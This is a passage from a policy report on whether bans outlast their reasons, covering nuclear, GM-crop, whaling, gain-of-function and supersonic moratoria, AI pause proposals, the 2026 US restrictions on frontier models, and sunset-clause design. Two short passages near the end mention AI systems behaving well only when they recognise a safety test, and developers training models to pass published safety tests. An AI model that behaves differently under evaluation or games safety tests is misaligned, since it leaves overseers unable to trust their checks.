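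No one in California can satisfy the condition for ending the ban. Federal law required the government to start collecting used fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but lawsuits, technical problems and poor management dogged the project, and Congress stopped funding it after 2010. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), neither the Energy Commission nor the NRC has ever found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste, which suggests the engineering is possible, but California's condition requires American approval.

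The law also discouraged officials from finding out what it cost. In 2021 the state's energy agencies modelled ways to reach 100% zero-carbon electricity by 2045. They agreed that nuclear power counted as clean but left it out of their scenarios because of the ban, so legislators could not learn from the study whether new reactors would make the target cheaper to reach.

Legislators have tried to change the law since at least 2008, when they proposed a full repeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. Bills to amend it failed in 2024 and January 2026. In February 2026, Lisa Calderon, a Democrat in the state assembly, introduced a bill to exempt certain advanced reactors, which would have effectively ended the ban, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026).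 By mid-April the legislature had reduced the bill to a study. The assembly passed that version 71 to 1 in its final vote, and the governor signed it on 30 September.

The final text of *AB 2647* (GovBuddy, 2026) leaves California's half-century-old ban in place and adds no new condition for ending it. It requires the Energy Commission to assess new nuclear plants by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to state law, including the two sections that contain the ban. It also lets agencies consider nuclear power in their planning despite the ban.

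No single industry keeps the law in place. The utility Southern California Edison and the building unions supported the bill. Its opponents included Sierra Club California, Physicians for Social Responsibility and residents' groups near old nuclear sites, who thought the planned study would be biased and understate the cost of waste. One opponent, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, defends the ban in the Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, arguing that the country is no closer to a responsible solution than it was fifty years ago.

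California's legislature was right to fear open-ended costs from used fuel. The federal government's failure to collect it has already cost taxpayers more than $10 billion in damages paid to utilities. But American plants have stored used fuel on their own sites for decades without a serious release of radiation, and the cost of storage is now much easier to estimate than it was in 1976. California could replace its ban on new reactors with a requirement that builders set aside money for long storage. The state has already accepted more waste from an existing plant. In 2022 it allowed PG&E's Diablo Canyon, which the ban never covered, to run for up to five more years, until 2029 and 2030 for its two units.

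The ban probably had little effect in California for its first thirty years, because utilities in other states were not ordering reactors either. It matters more now that companies want to build reactors.

### Bans whose dates came and went

Germany's moratorium had the shortest deadline. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months while experts reviewed all German plants. Her coalition had extended the reactors' working lives only the previous autumn. In May, the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and parliament followed that recommendation in the summer. Jarvis and colleagues later estimated the air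 pollution caused by the phase-out. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

Barnett cites Germany's nuclear moratorium as a temporary pause that became entrenched. But an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel had interrupted the phase-out by extending reactor lifetimes. The moratorium gave a long-standing anti-nuclear movement its opportunity. A pause is more likely to become permanent where much of the public already wanted a permanent ban, so Germany is only limited evidence of what happens when almost everybody expects a pause to end.

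In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The moratorium exempted research, and the government funded a programme of about thirty studies on the crops' risks and benefits. The programme's 2012 report found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification as such. Parliament extended the moratorium that December anyway. It has now done so five times, most recently until the end of 2030.

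This looks more like ossification than the German case does, because the reassuring evidence came from a programme designed to inform the decision. The Swiss also had a working sunset clause, but supporters of the ban won every renewal because many consumers dislike genetically modified food and farmers can charge more for unmodified food. The same research programme found that the available crops would bring Swiss farmers only small gains. If a ban sacrifices little, R*(D) can remain fairly strict even when D is low, but that is a weak reason for a complete prohibition.

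The International Whaling Commission, in which governments jointly regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. Its scientists produced an assessment and also devised a procedure that calculates a safe catch from estimates of a population's size and its past catches, with a wide margin for error. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it, because members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships. Lifting the moratorium requires three quarters of the votes, and many governments now oppose commercial whaling on principle.

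Norway, which had formally objected to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same in its own waters. The moratorium survives partly because the members who most wanted to end it could stop obeying it.

### A pause that came back

The gain-of-function research that worries people alters a virus in ways that may help it spread or cause worse disease. Its defenders say it can identify dangerous mutations before they appear in nature. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It promised to use the pause to write a policy for reviewing future projects. It released that policy in December 2017 and ended the pause the same day, although the danger had not obviously changed.

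In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written stricter rules, and an end to all such funding in countries including China. Between the two pauses, the Covid-19 pandemic persuaded many people that a laboratory accident could kill millions, though scientists still dispute whether one started it. A government has good reason to restore a restriction if it comes to think the danger is larger. When Barnett wrote in 2023, the first pause was an example of a ban that was quickly lifted, but it would be hard to classify now.

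### Supersonic flight

In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, to protect people from sonic booms. The FAA acknowledged that the rule could change, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes, but it never called the ban temporary. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so no American manufacturer had a product to defend.

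The rule limited speed, although the problem was noise, so a supersonic aircraft that produced no audible boom was still illegal. That made little difference until engineers learned to make quieter aircraft. In 2003 NASA and its partners showed that reshaping a jet's nose softened its boom. A plane flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude can also avoid a boom on the ground, because the warmer air below bends the shock wave back upwards. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a test aircraft early in 2025. The FAA had always allowed test flights by special permission, so researchers could gather the evidence against the ban while it was in force.

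In June 2025, an executive order directed the FAA to repeal its ban on overland supersonic flight. The agency proposed to do so on 2 July 2026, calling the rule "outdated" and "unnecessary", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Operators would still need FAA approval, but the main limit would be on the sonic boom, which could raise air pressure at ground level by at most 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The airliner Concorde raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times as much. The ban still applied at the end of August, and the order gives the FAA until June 2027 to set permanent noise standards.

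If 2003 is when good evidence became available, the ban stayed too strict for more than twenty years. For most of that time nobody had an aircraft to sell, so the extra strictness did little harm. Like the NRC's reactor rules, the ban changed when companies wanted to build something and a president supported them.

### Lasting bans that may be right

Governments have kept the treaty against above-ground nuclear tests for more than sixty years, and few people think they should abandon it. Fallout from a test is as dangerous as it was in 1963, and countries that wanted to go on testing could do so underground. Bans on human cloning have also lasted for decades. Cloned animals still often die before or soon after birth, which is reason enough not to try cloning people.

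Many people would oppose cloning even if it were safe, just as many would oppose killing whales that are in no danger of extinction. Safety research cannot answer these objections. If a moratorium begins as a response to danger and its supporters later come to think the activity wrong in itself, they may sincerely deny that the restriction is out of date. This report judges ossification only by whether a restriction still matches the danger, so its definition cannot settle whether they are right. In such a case, however, the original exit condition no longer matters to the people who would have to apply it.

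### Why famous cases give no base rate

These cases can't give a precise estimate of q, the chance that a restriction ossifies once the danger recedes. Reassuring evidence about the original danger arrived most clearly for recombinant DNA, Swiss crops, supersonic flight and German reactors. Only the DNA rules loosened within a few years, which would put q at three out of four. Even if these four were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%.

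The bans people cite are not a random sample. People who fear a permanent AI pause remember nuclear power, and people who favour a pause remember Asilomar. Hardly anyone remembers a town that stopped approving some kind of building for six months and then started again. Bans still in force are also easier to notice, which makes long bans seem more common than they are. Suppose governments begin ten moratoria every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts fifty. After fifty years, 9 short ones and 50 long ones will be in force. Someone who surveyed them would conclude that about 85% of moratoria last for decades, when only 10% do.

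The count also changes with small decisions about which cases to include. Adding whaling would raise q to four out of five, but only if the commission's task is to prevent extinction rather than to protect whales for their own sake. Leaving out Germany because its phase-out predated Fukushima would lower q to two out of three. The German and Californian bans are also not fully independent cases, since anti-nuclear campaigners in different countries learned from one another. To get a usable rate, a researcher would have to list every moratorium that one kind of government imposed in one period, and find out separately in which cases the danger had receded.

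## Whether restrictions on AI would follow the same course

The danger from AI does not look remote at the end of 2026, because AI capabilities are advancing fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. An AI restriction that outlives its reasons is therefore still hypothetical, and predictions about it have to rely on comparisons with other technologies and on the few months in which the American government has restricted particular models.

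### Predictions about a long pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He measures the delay from when advanced AI would have spread if governments had left it alone, so a twelve-year ban that set the technology back by only eight years would not count.

He describes three routes to such a delay. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a pause meant to be short. Or they might write rules so strict that no company could meet them, which is how he explains much of the stagnation of American nuclear power. The nuclear record is weaker evidence for this last route than he assumes, because slow growth in demand and cheap gas caused much of that stagnation. Strict licensing is most likely to stop an industry that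 already has other reasons not to build, whereas AI companies are eager to build.

Barnett also raises a problem that reactors never posed. During a pause on training, engineers might keep making better chips and inventing better methods. When the pause ended, companies could use all of them at once, and capabilities might jump very quickly. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. It grows every year, so a government might find it more dangerous to lift a pause after ten years than after two, even if its original fear had faded. By contrast, the decades in which utilities built no reactors did not make the ones the NRC approved in 2012 any more dangerous.

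Bostrom thinks a pause that a leading company imposes on itself is the least likely to become permanent, and a tightly enforced treaty the most likely. But he estimates that any company's current lead is a few months, so a company's own pause would be very short. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle. He writes that a law allowing advanced AI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that legislators could find it hard to define the standards precisely enough.

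Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, finds a halt like the nuclear one plausible and is less worried by it. After the United States stopped starting new reactors in the late 1970s, other industries kept growing. There was no war or economic collapse, though someone who knew about the halt in advance might have expected one. Heninger expects much the same if regulation stopped AI, and he would accept the loss to avoid a risk of human extinction. Most of his historical examples are pauses of about 50 years, so he is cautious about applying them to much longer ones.

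He is probably right that society would carry on. But a country can look normal while it suffers a large loss. The United States did when coal plants killed people who would have lived if planned reactors had been finished, and few of the victims' families knew the cause.

In Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "pause" because it suggests researchers will soon find a reliable way to control AI, after which the rules could ease. He sees little reason to expect this, so if the rules last as long as regulators express concern, they could last a very long time. He also writes that agencies tend to widen their scope and that AI has no clear border with other software. In Overcoming Bias' *This Time Is Always Different*, he adds that no committee with the power to delay a change until it seems good has ever waited and then allowed it. He writes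 that such committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

Hanson's claim is too strong. The FDA waits until a drug seems good enough and then approves it, and the NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules less than three years after issuing them. The claim is more plausible where a government has blocked a whole technology. Outside pressure, rather than the regulators' own judgement, did most to reopen the rules on new reactors and supersonic flight.

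Katja Grace's *AI pause* (2026) responds to people who favour a pause eventually but not yet. They hope to study the most advanced AI possible during the pause, and they fear a public backlash if it comes early and no danger appears. Grace argues that governments cannot time a pause precisely, and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are. She also expects a first pause to make a second one easier, because the systems for pausing would already exist and people would have seen a pause work.

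One reader objected, citing the nuclear precedent. Once a government creates a body to prevent a technology, the reader wrote, "it simply never has any incentive to let the thing happen". Grace and the reader both expect the machinery built for a first pause to outlast it. Grace values it as preparation for the next emergency, while the reader expects officials to keep using it when there is none.

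### American restrictions in 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a style of regulation that relies on broad executive discretion.

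On 12 June the government used that discretion to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

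Restrictions had meanwhile spread to OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion, and its author had argued from the start that the voluntary order would in practice make approval compulsory.

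The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) explains that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

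The ban on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, which is evidence against the idea that AI restrictions are inherently hard to remove. Anthropic was losing the use of its best products every day and could make its case to the officials who had imposed the ban, who could lift it without a public comment period. But the episode is weak evidence about q, the chance that a restriction stays once the danger has receded, because nobody had shown that the danger had receded. The motives for the ban are also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude.

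The approval system is more likely to last than the ban was. A president could drop it quickly because it rests on discretion, but its secrecy makes it harder to challenge. Anyone could read the NRC's 1972 list of hearing findings and petition against it, and it still lasted almost 54 years. A company that cannot read the criteria for approving models would struggle to show that they were outdated.

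Amodei wants the government to have a formal power of this kind. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that in June he called for compulsory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and said that stricter rules might be needed if AI became more dangerous. His company argues in its policy framework, published under the same title as his essay, that it is no longer enough for developers to disclose their safety practices. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

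### Rivals and substitutes

When the United States stopped starting reactors, it did not fall behind France or South Korea in any way that alarmed its military leaders. Foreign competition did eventually help to loosen the rules, but only decades later, when supporters of the ADVANCE Act worried about Russian and Chinese reactor sales. With AI, concern about competition appeared less than three weeks after the new limits, when RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 29 June that they could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese rivals. Rivalry therefore makes a lasting national pause less likely, but it also raises the risk that a government will lift a justified one too soon.

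A treaty would change these incentives if every rival obeyed it. No country would fall behind by waiting, and none would see a rival benefiting from the new systems. Barnett doubts that such a treaty could hold. Governments have tried for years to eliminate tax havens and failed, because a small country gains so much by refusing to take part. He thinks a country that built advanced AI alone would gain far more.

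Heninger answers that innovation does not move abroad easily. It depends on clusters of skilled people, suppliers and investors, and when regulation destroys a cluster, the work often stops. Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well. His argument is sound for countries without an AI industry but weaker for China, which already has laboratories close to the frontier.

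Substitutes also affect how long people tolerate a restriction. Coal and gas plants replaced the missing reactors so completely that customers noticed nothing, so few complained. A business that loses access to an American model may be able to switch to an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers so that anyone can run it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework does not restrict open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

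Governments would find it hard to close this gap. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, although export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

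Good substitutes make a restriction easier to tolerate and so more likely to last. But in AI the substitute may be as dangerous as the restricted product and may come from a rival. Officials would then have reason to notice that the restriction was achieving little. The worst outcome would be a licence that still bound American companies after the risky work had moved elsewhere, because it would keep most of a restriction's drawbacks and few of its benefits.

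### Falling costs and compute thresholds

No utility in 2010 could build a reactor for a tenth of what it had cost in 1980. Computing power does get cheaper, by half every two to three years since 1945, according to Barnett. If an international ban made chips F times as expensive and their price then halved every h years, it would return to its old level after

t = h × log₂F

A 1,000% rise in cost makes F equal to 11, so t is 7 to 10 years. Better algorithms shorten this time. In computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If algorithms for training advanced AI improved as quickly, the cost of a given model would return to its old level in about two years.

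Hanson gives a steeper estimate, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year. This is the cost of using models rather than training them, but it affects how many people can get access to a powerful model. All of these trends come from years without a pause. Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

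Falling costs will therefore tend to weaken a ban whose terms stay fixed, and nothing similar happened to the rules on reactors. A government could respond by extending the ban from a few data centres to smaller ones, and then to ordinary computers. Regulations normally ratchet up after an accident, but here cheaper chips would be enough. Hanson fears that an agency would end up supervising most software and hardware. Barnett thinks that only a worldwide police state could sustain a ban for more than a few decades, and that the resulting distrust might outlast the ban.

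Many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or compute. Suppose a law passed in 2027 requires a licence for any training run that uses at least as much compute as $100 million buys that year. If prices halve every two and a half years, the same amount of compute will cost about $6 million in 2037. Universities and medium-sized companies could then afford such runs, but they would all need licences. If experience had by then shown that models of that size were harmless, the rule would have ossified even though nobody had tightened it.

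The same fixed threshold could end up restricting harmless models and also become too lax to cover dangerous ones. If the compute needed for a given capability fell as fast as it has in computer vision, a dangerous model that needs 100 times the permitted compute in 2027 would need less than the limit after about five years.

A limit based on AI capability can quickly become outdated. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2026 an engineer commenting on Overcoming Bias observed that a Qwen model running on a single commercial graphics chip could match the best coding models of a year earlier, which were already well beyond GPT-4. If the letter's limit had become law and never been updated, it would now cover software that people run at home.

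Hanson considers a rule that would cover only the most powerful AI systems of the day, so that older levels of ability would automatically become exempt. He thinks the rule would still apply to more and more companies if it held the leaders back, because others would catch up with them.

### Companies and voters

American utilities did little to resist rules for new reactors because they had no plans to build any. AI companies replace their models within months, so each new model would need another approval, much as each new medicine does. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry reeling after it had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and says some people in it wished for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said at once that they should not become "the long-term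 default". AI companies will therefore press constantly to loosen any licences that slow them down, unless the largest companies decide that those licences keep competitors out.

Under a complete ban on frontier training, this pressure might fade. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models, as utilities did from their running reactors, and the ban would spare all of them the enormous cost of the next model. Engineers who wanted to build it would leave for other work. After ten years, the companies might lobby mainly for lighter rules on existing products, the kind of relief nuclear utilities got in the 1980s and 1990s.

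Voters could also keep a restriction in place. Grace says that the public "substantially hates AI" but feels powerless to stop it. One of her readers doubts this, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years, and another suspects that blocking AI releases could be among Trump's most popular moves. Barnett expects that some people would try to extend a safety pause to protect jobs. Evidence that AI had become safe would not address their concern, just as the Swiss research programme did not address the objections of shoppers who disliked modified food. If jobs became the main reason for a pause, it could easily outlast the danger.

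### Proof of safety and the cost of a mistake

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will melt from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but they have no comparable method for a large AI model. Barnett doubts that anyone will be able to prove one safe within decades. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives another reason for doubt, which is the growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current systems are beginning to show awareness of their own situation. A system that recognised a safety test might behave well only because it was being tested.

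Hanson argues that people learn to control things mostly by observing and handling examples of them, so a pause would teach researchers little. A reader on Overcoming Bias disagrees, estimating that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes that companies could avoid by applying what they already know. If so, slower development could make AI safer without any new discovery, but officials would still struggle to verify the improvement. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore probably last far too long, while one requiring reasonable assurance, as the NRC's standard does, would at least allow the regulator to grant approval.

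A mistake could do much more harm with AI than with nuclear power. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, may eventually kill thousands of people, or tens of thousands by the highest estimates. People who fear superintelligence think that everyone could die if a government lifts an AI pause too soon.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. Even if a successful superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, waiting another year would save more of the people now alive than it would let die, as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. The same comparison gives a strong case against delaying a reactor, because a year without one causes about 190 deaths if coal replaces its output and prevents fewer than one on average.

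Häggström would require even more before ending a pause. He cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Anyone who shares these values will think a strict rule is justified at a level of danger that Bostrom would accept.

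High stakes make long restrictions more likely, but they also make it less likely that a long restriction has ossified. They give regulators who want to keep an outdated rule a lasting excuse, because nobody can show that the chance of extinction is exactly zero.

### If transformative AI is decades away

Transformative AI would change the economy and daily life about as much as the industrial revolution did. If a pause on large training runs is still in force in 2032, and researchers find good evidence that transformative AI needs 40 more years of work, should the government lift the pause?

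A pause in 2032 would add very little safety. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, which would still be four decades away. He also warns that people who sit through a pause that seems pointless may refuse a later one that matters. Grace hopes instead that practice will make the next pause easier. Her readers argued, without settling the question, about whether Covid-19 had left countries more or less willing to accept emergency measures. Their disagreement suggests that a first pause makes later ones easier only if people afterwards think it was worthwhile.

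The pause would also do less harm than it would if superintelligence were close. Superintelligence would not arrive before 2072 even without a pause, so the pause would not deprive anyone of a cure in 2035. If ten years of restrictions stopped half of the relevant research, superintelligence would arrive five years later, in 2077. In Bostrom's simplest model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year, so only about 37% of the people alive in 2032 would live to see 2072. If the future is also discounted at 3% a year, as he does in some versions, the loss to people alive in 2032 counts for about 11% of what it would if the technology were ready at once. Someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born would not reduce the loss in this way.

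Medical advances over forty years could also change how long a pause is justified. Bostrom imagines that we become confident age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to live through a 50-year wait, with a smaller risk of dying during it than during a ten-year wait today. So the justified pause might grow longer even as the danger became more distant.

The old rule would be poor insurance against a danger that had yet to arrive, though some would keep it for that purpose. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of about 65,000 in 40 years, and a training run that costs $1 million at the start costs about $15 at the end. Few technologies improve at a constant rate for that long, but even a fraction of this change would leave a rule about large data centres with little to regulate. The government would do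 better to drop the ban and keep some staff who understand the technology and could act quickly.

Even a mild restriction can cause a long delay over such a period. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation of models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposes, stops all progress while it lasts. Ten years of progress would then take 13 to 15 years. If nobody repealed the rule, the total delay would reach Barnett's ten-year mark after 30 years with the longer wait and 40 with the shorter. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could do other work during each wait.

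### What a pause on training would forgo

A ban on training more powerful models would leave existing ones in use. American reactors more than doubled their output between 1979 and 1990 even though utilities started no new projects. Businesses could likewise get much more out of existing AI by connecting it to their records, training their staff to use it and building it into machines. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could also keep improving if the law did not cover them.

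*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* warns that halting AI would be like halting technology itself, because AI will soon be the source of nearly all economic growth. One reader replied that if AI stopped getting more intelligent at its 2027 level, the economy would still eventually grow by well over 5% a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other work. If AI kept getting more intelligent, the reader thought growth of more than 10% a year was close to inevitable.

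These growth rates are guesses, and few rich countries have sustained even the lower one in recent decades, but they suggest the size of c, the yearly cost of excess restriction. After ten years, an economy growing at 5% is 63% larger and one growing at 10% is 159% larger, so the halt would leave people richer than they are today but 37% poorer than they could have been. The gap would also keep widening, since people would gradually run out of new uses for the old models.

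Some benefits require more capable systems. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases, which the models of 2026 might never do, however much work went into them. Other losses would depend on how legislators drafted the pause. If they exempted national security, as Bostrom fears, military laboratories would keep developing such systems, and civilians would lose the benefits while still facing some of the danger.

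Unlike a ban on training, the June restrictions took finished models away from customers but did not forbid Anthropic to develop new ones. One reader of Grace's post called a pause on deployment alone "in many ways worse than useless", and another pointed out that it keeps outside researchers from examining a model for faults while its makers continue to work on it.

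## How a pause can be written so that it can end

Some restrictions last partly because of how officials wrote them. California tied its reactor ban to a federal decision that the state could not make, and the FAA's rule on supersonic flight set no condition for its own repeal. Supporters of an AI pause can therefore answer the argument from ossification by promising to draft more carefully. They have several devices to choose from:

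| Device | How it works | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses on a set date unless its supporters get it renewed | The restriction ends |
| Measurable exit condition | The law names a fact or test that ends the restriction | The restriction usually stays until someone certifies the result |
| Deemed approval | An application counts as approved once the regulator misses a deadline | The applicant may go ahead |
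| Scheduled outside review | People outside the agency assess the rule at fixed intervals | The restriction stays |
| Adjusting threshold | A formula or regular update moves the limit as technology changes | A formula still moves the limit |
| Duty to count forgone benefits | The regulator must weigh what the public loses | The restriction stays |
| Research exemption | Scientists may do the work that would show whether the danger remains | Research continues, but the restriction stays |

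Sunset clauses, deemed approval and formulas take effect even if officials do nothing. The other devices supply evidence or reasons, but someone still has to act on them.

### How often sunset clauses end anything

A Texas agency under a sunset clause closes on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes, about 7 for every 100 reviews, and merged or transferred another 54. But nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the latest cycle did not face abolition, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). Most agencies probably also do useful work, so the low rate of abolition does not prove that the reviews are a formality.

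Occupational licences are a harder test, because some protect the public from very little. Researchers writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 36 American states had passed sunset laws since the 1970s, and that about half of those states later repealed or suspended them. Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence, and legislatures usually ignored them when they did. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature kept the licences each time. The researchers found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, and in four of them attempts to restore the licence soon followed.

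*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) explains why an expiry date can fall short of its purpose, which is to make a rule's supporters prove their case again. The supporters know in advance when to mobilise, and they have expertise and shared interests that officials in charge of cutting regulation cannot match. The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, which parliament has renewed five times, fits this account.

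However, temporary laws often lapse. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to the common assumption. Some temporary laws meet a short-lived need and have no defenders afterward, so a restriction with an agency and public supporters may lapse less often. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) studied emergency laws on terrorism and Covid-19 and concluded that sunset clauses often fail to end such measures.

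A sunset clause can also change a rule without ending it. The Mercatus Center describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives legislators more influence over agencies. An agency may drop its worst rules to avoid being abolished. Texas has enacted 80% of its sunset commission's recommendations since 2001.

The threat seems to weaken with repetition. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of about 60 years of state data, in which gains tapered off about five years after a state adopted sunset provisions. Early reviews probably removed the weakest programmes, and the surviving agencies learned how to pass them. The same study links the provisions to a 27% rise in income per person within ten years, which is implausibly large for laws that close so few agencies. The estimate also shrinks when the researchers exclude states that lack a good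 comparison.

### Ending an unneeded ban and losing a needed one

Suppose nobody needs a ban any more. If it is open-ended and has a chance h of repeal each year, it lasts 1/h more years on average. If it expires every T years and legislators renew it with probability r each time, it lasts

T / (1 − r)

more years on average, counting from just after a renewal.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if h is 10%, the open-ended ban lasts an average of 10 years after the danger recedes. With a three-year sunset and a 50% chance of renewal, the average is 6 years if the danger recedes just after a renewal and 4.5 years if it recedes at a random point between renewals.

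These gains disappear if legislators renew the ban out of habit. If they renew it more than 70% of the time, the ban with the sunset would outlast the open-ended one, assuming nobody repeals it between expiry dates. That assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, since legislators who know a vote is coming may put off trying to repeal the ban sooner.

Now suppose the danger is real and each renewal passes with 90% probability. The chance that the ban lapses within five expiries, or 15 years, is

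1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If an open-ended ban meant to prevent the same danger had a 1% chance of repeal each year, it would have only a 14% chance of ending within 15 years. A sunset clause therefore makes a pause less likely to outlast its reasons, but more likely to end while the danger remains.

Whether to accept the trade depends on what each error costs. If an unneeded ban costs $50 billion a year, ending it four years sooner saves $200 billion. But the sunset also adds 27 percentage points to the chance of losing a needed ban. If the danger is as likely to recede as to remain, the sunset is worth having only if a mistaken lapse would cost less than about $740 billion ($200 billion divided by 0.27). If the feared disaster would cost $100 trillion, the chance of a lapse causing it must be less than about 0.74%.

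Rules that are still needed can lapse by accident. In July 2023, an American programme requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Drafters can limit the damage by having a milder rule, such as compulsory safety tests, replace a ban when it expires, though the milder rule may then need its own provision for ending.

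### Conditions, deadlines and outside reviewers

American law on endangered species uses measurable exit conditions. Since 1988 Congress has required officials to put them in each species' recovery plan where practicable. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed taking the bald eagle off the list in 1999, after its numbers had recovered, but did so only in 2007, after a Minnesota landowner who could not develop his land because of an eagle's nest had sued and won a court-ordered deadline. Officials can also take a species off the list before it meets every target in its plan, as an appeals court allowed the Service to do with a flying squirrel in 2012.

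An exit condition is more useful if somebody has the right to demand a decision on it. Drafters must also choose a measure that still indicates safety when companies try to score well on it. If a pause ended when models passed a published safety test, developers could train their models on similar questions, and passing would then be weaker evidence of safety.

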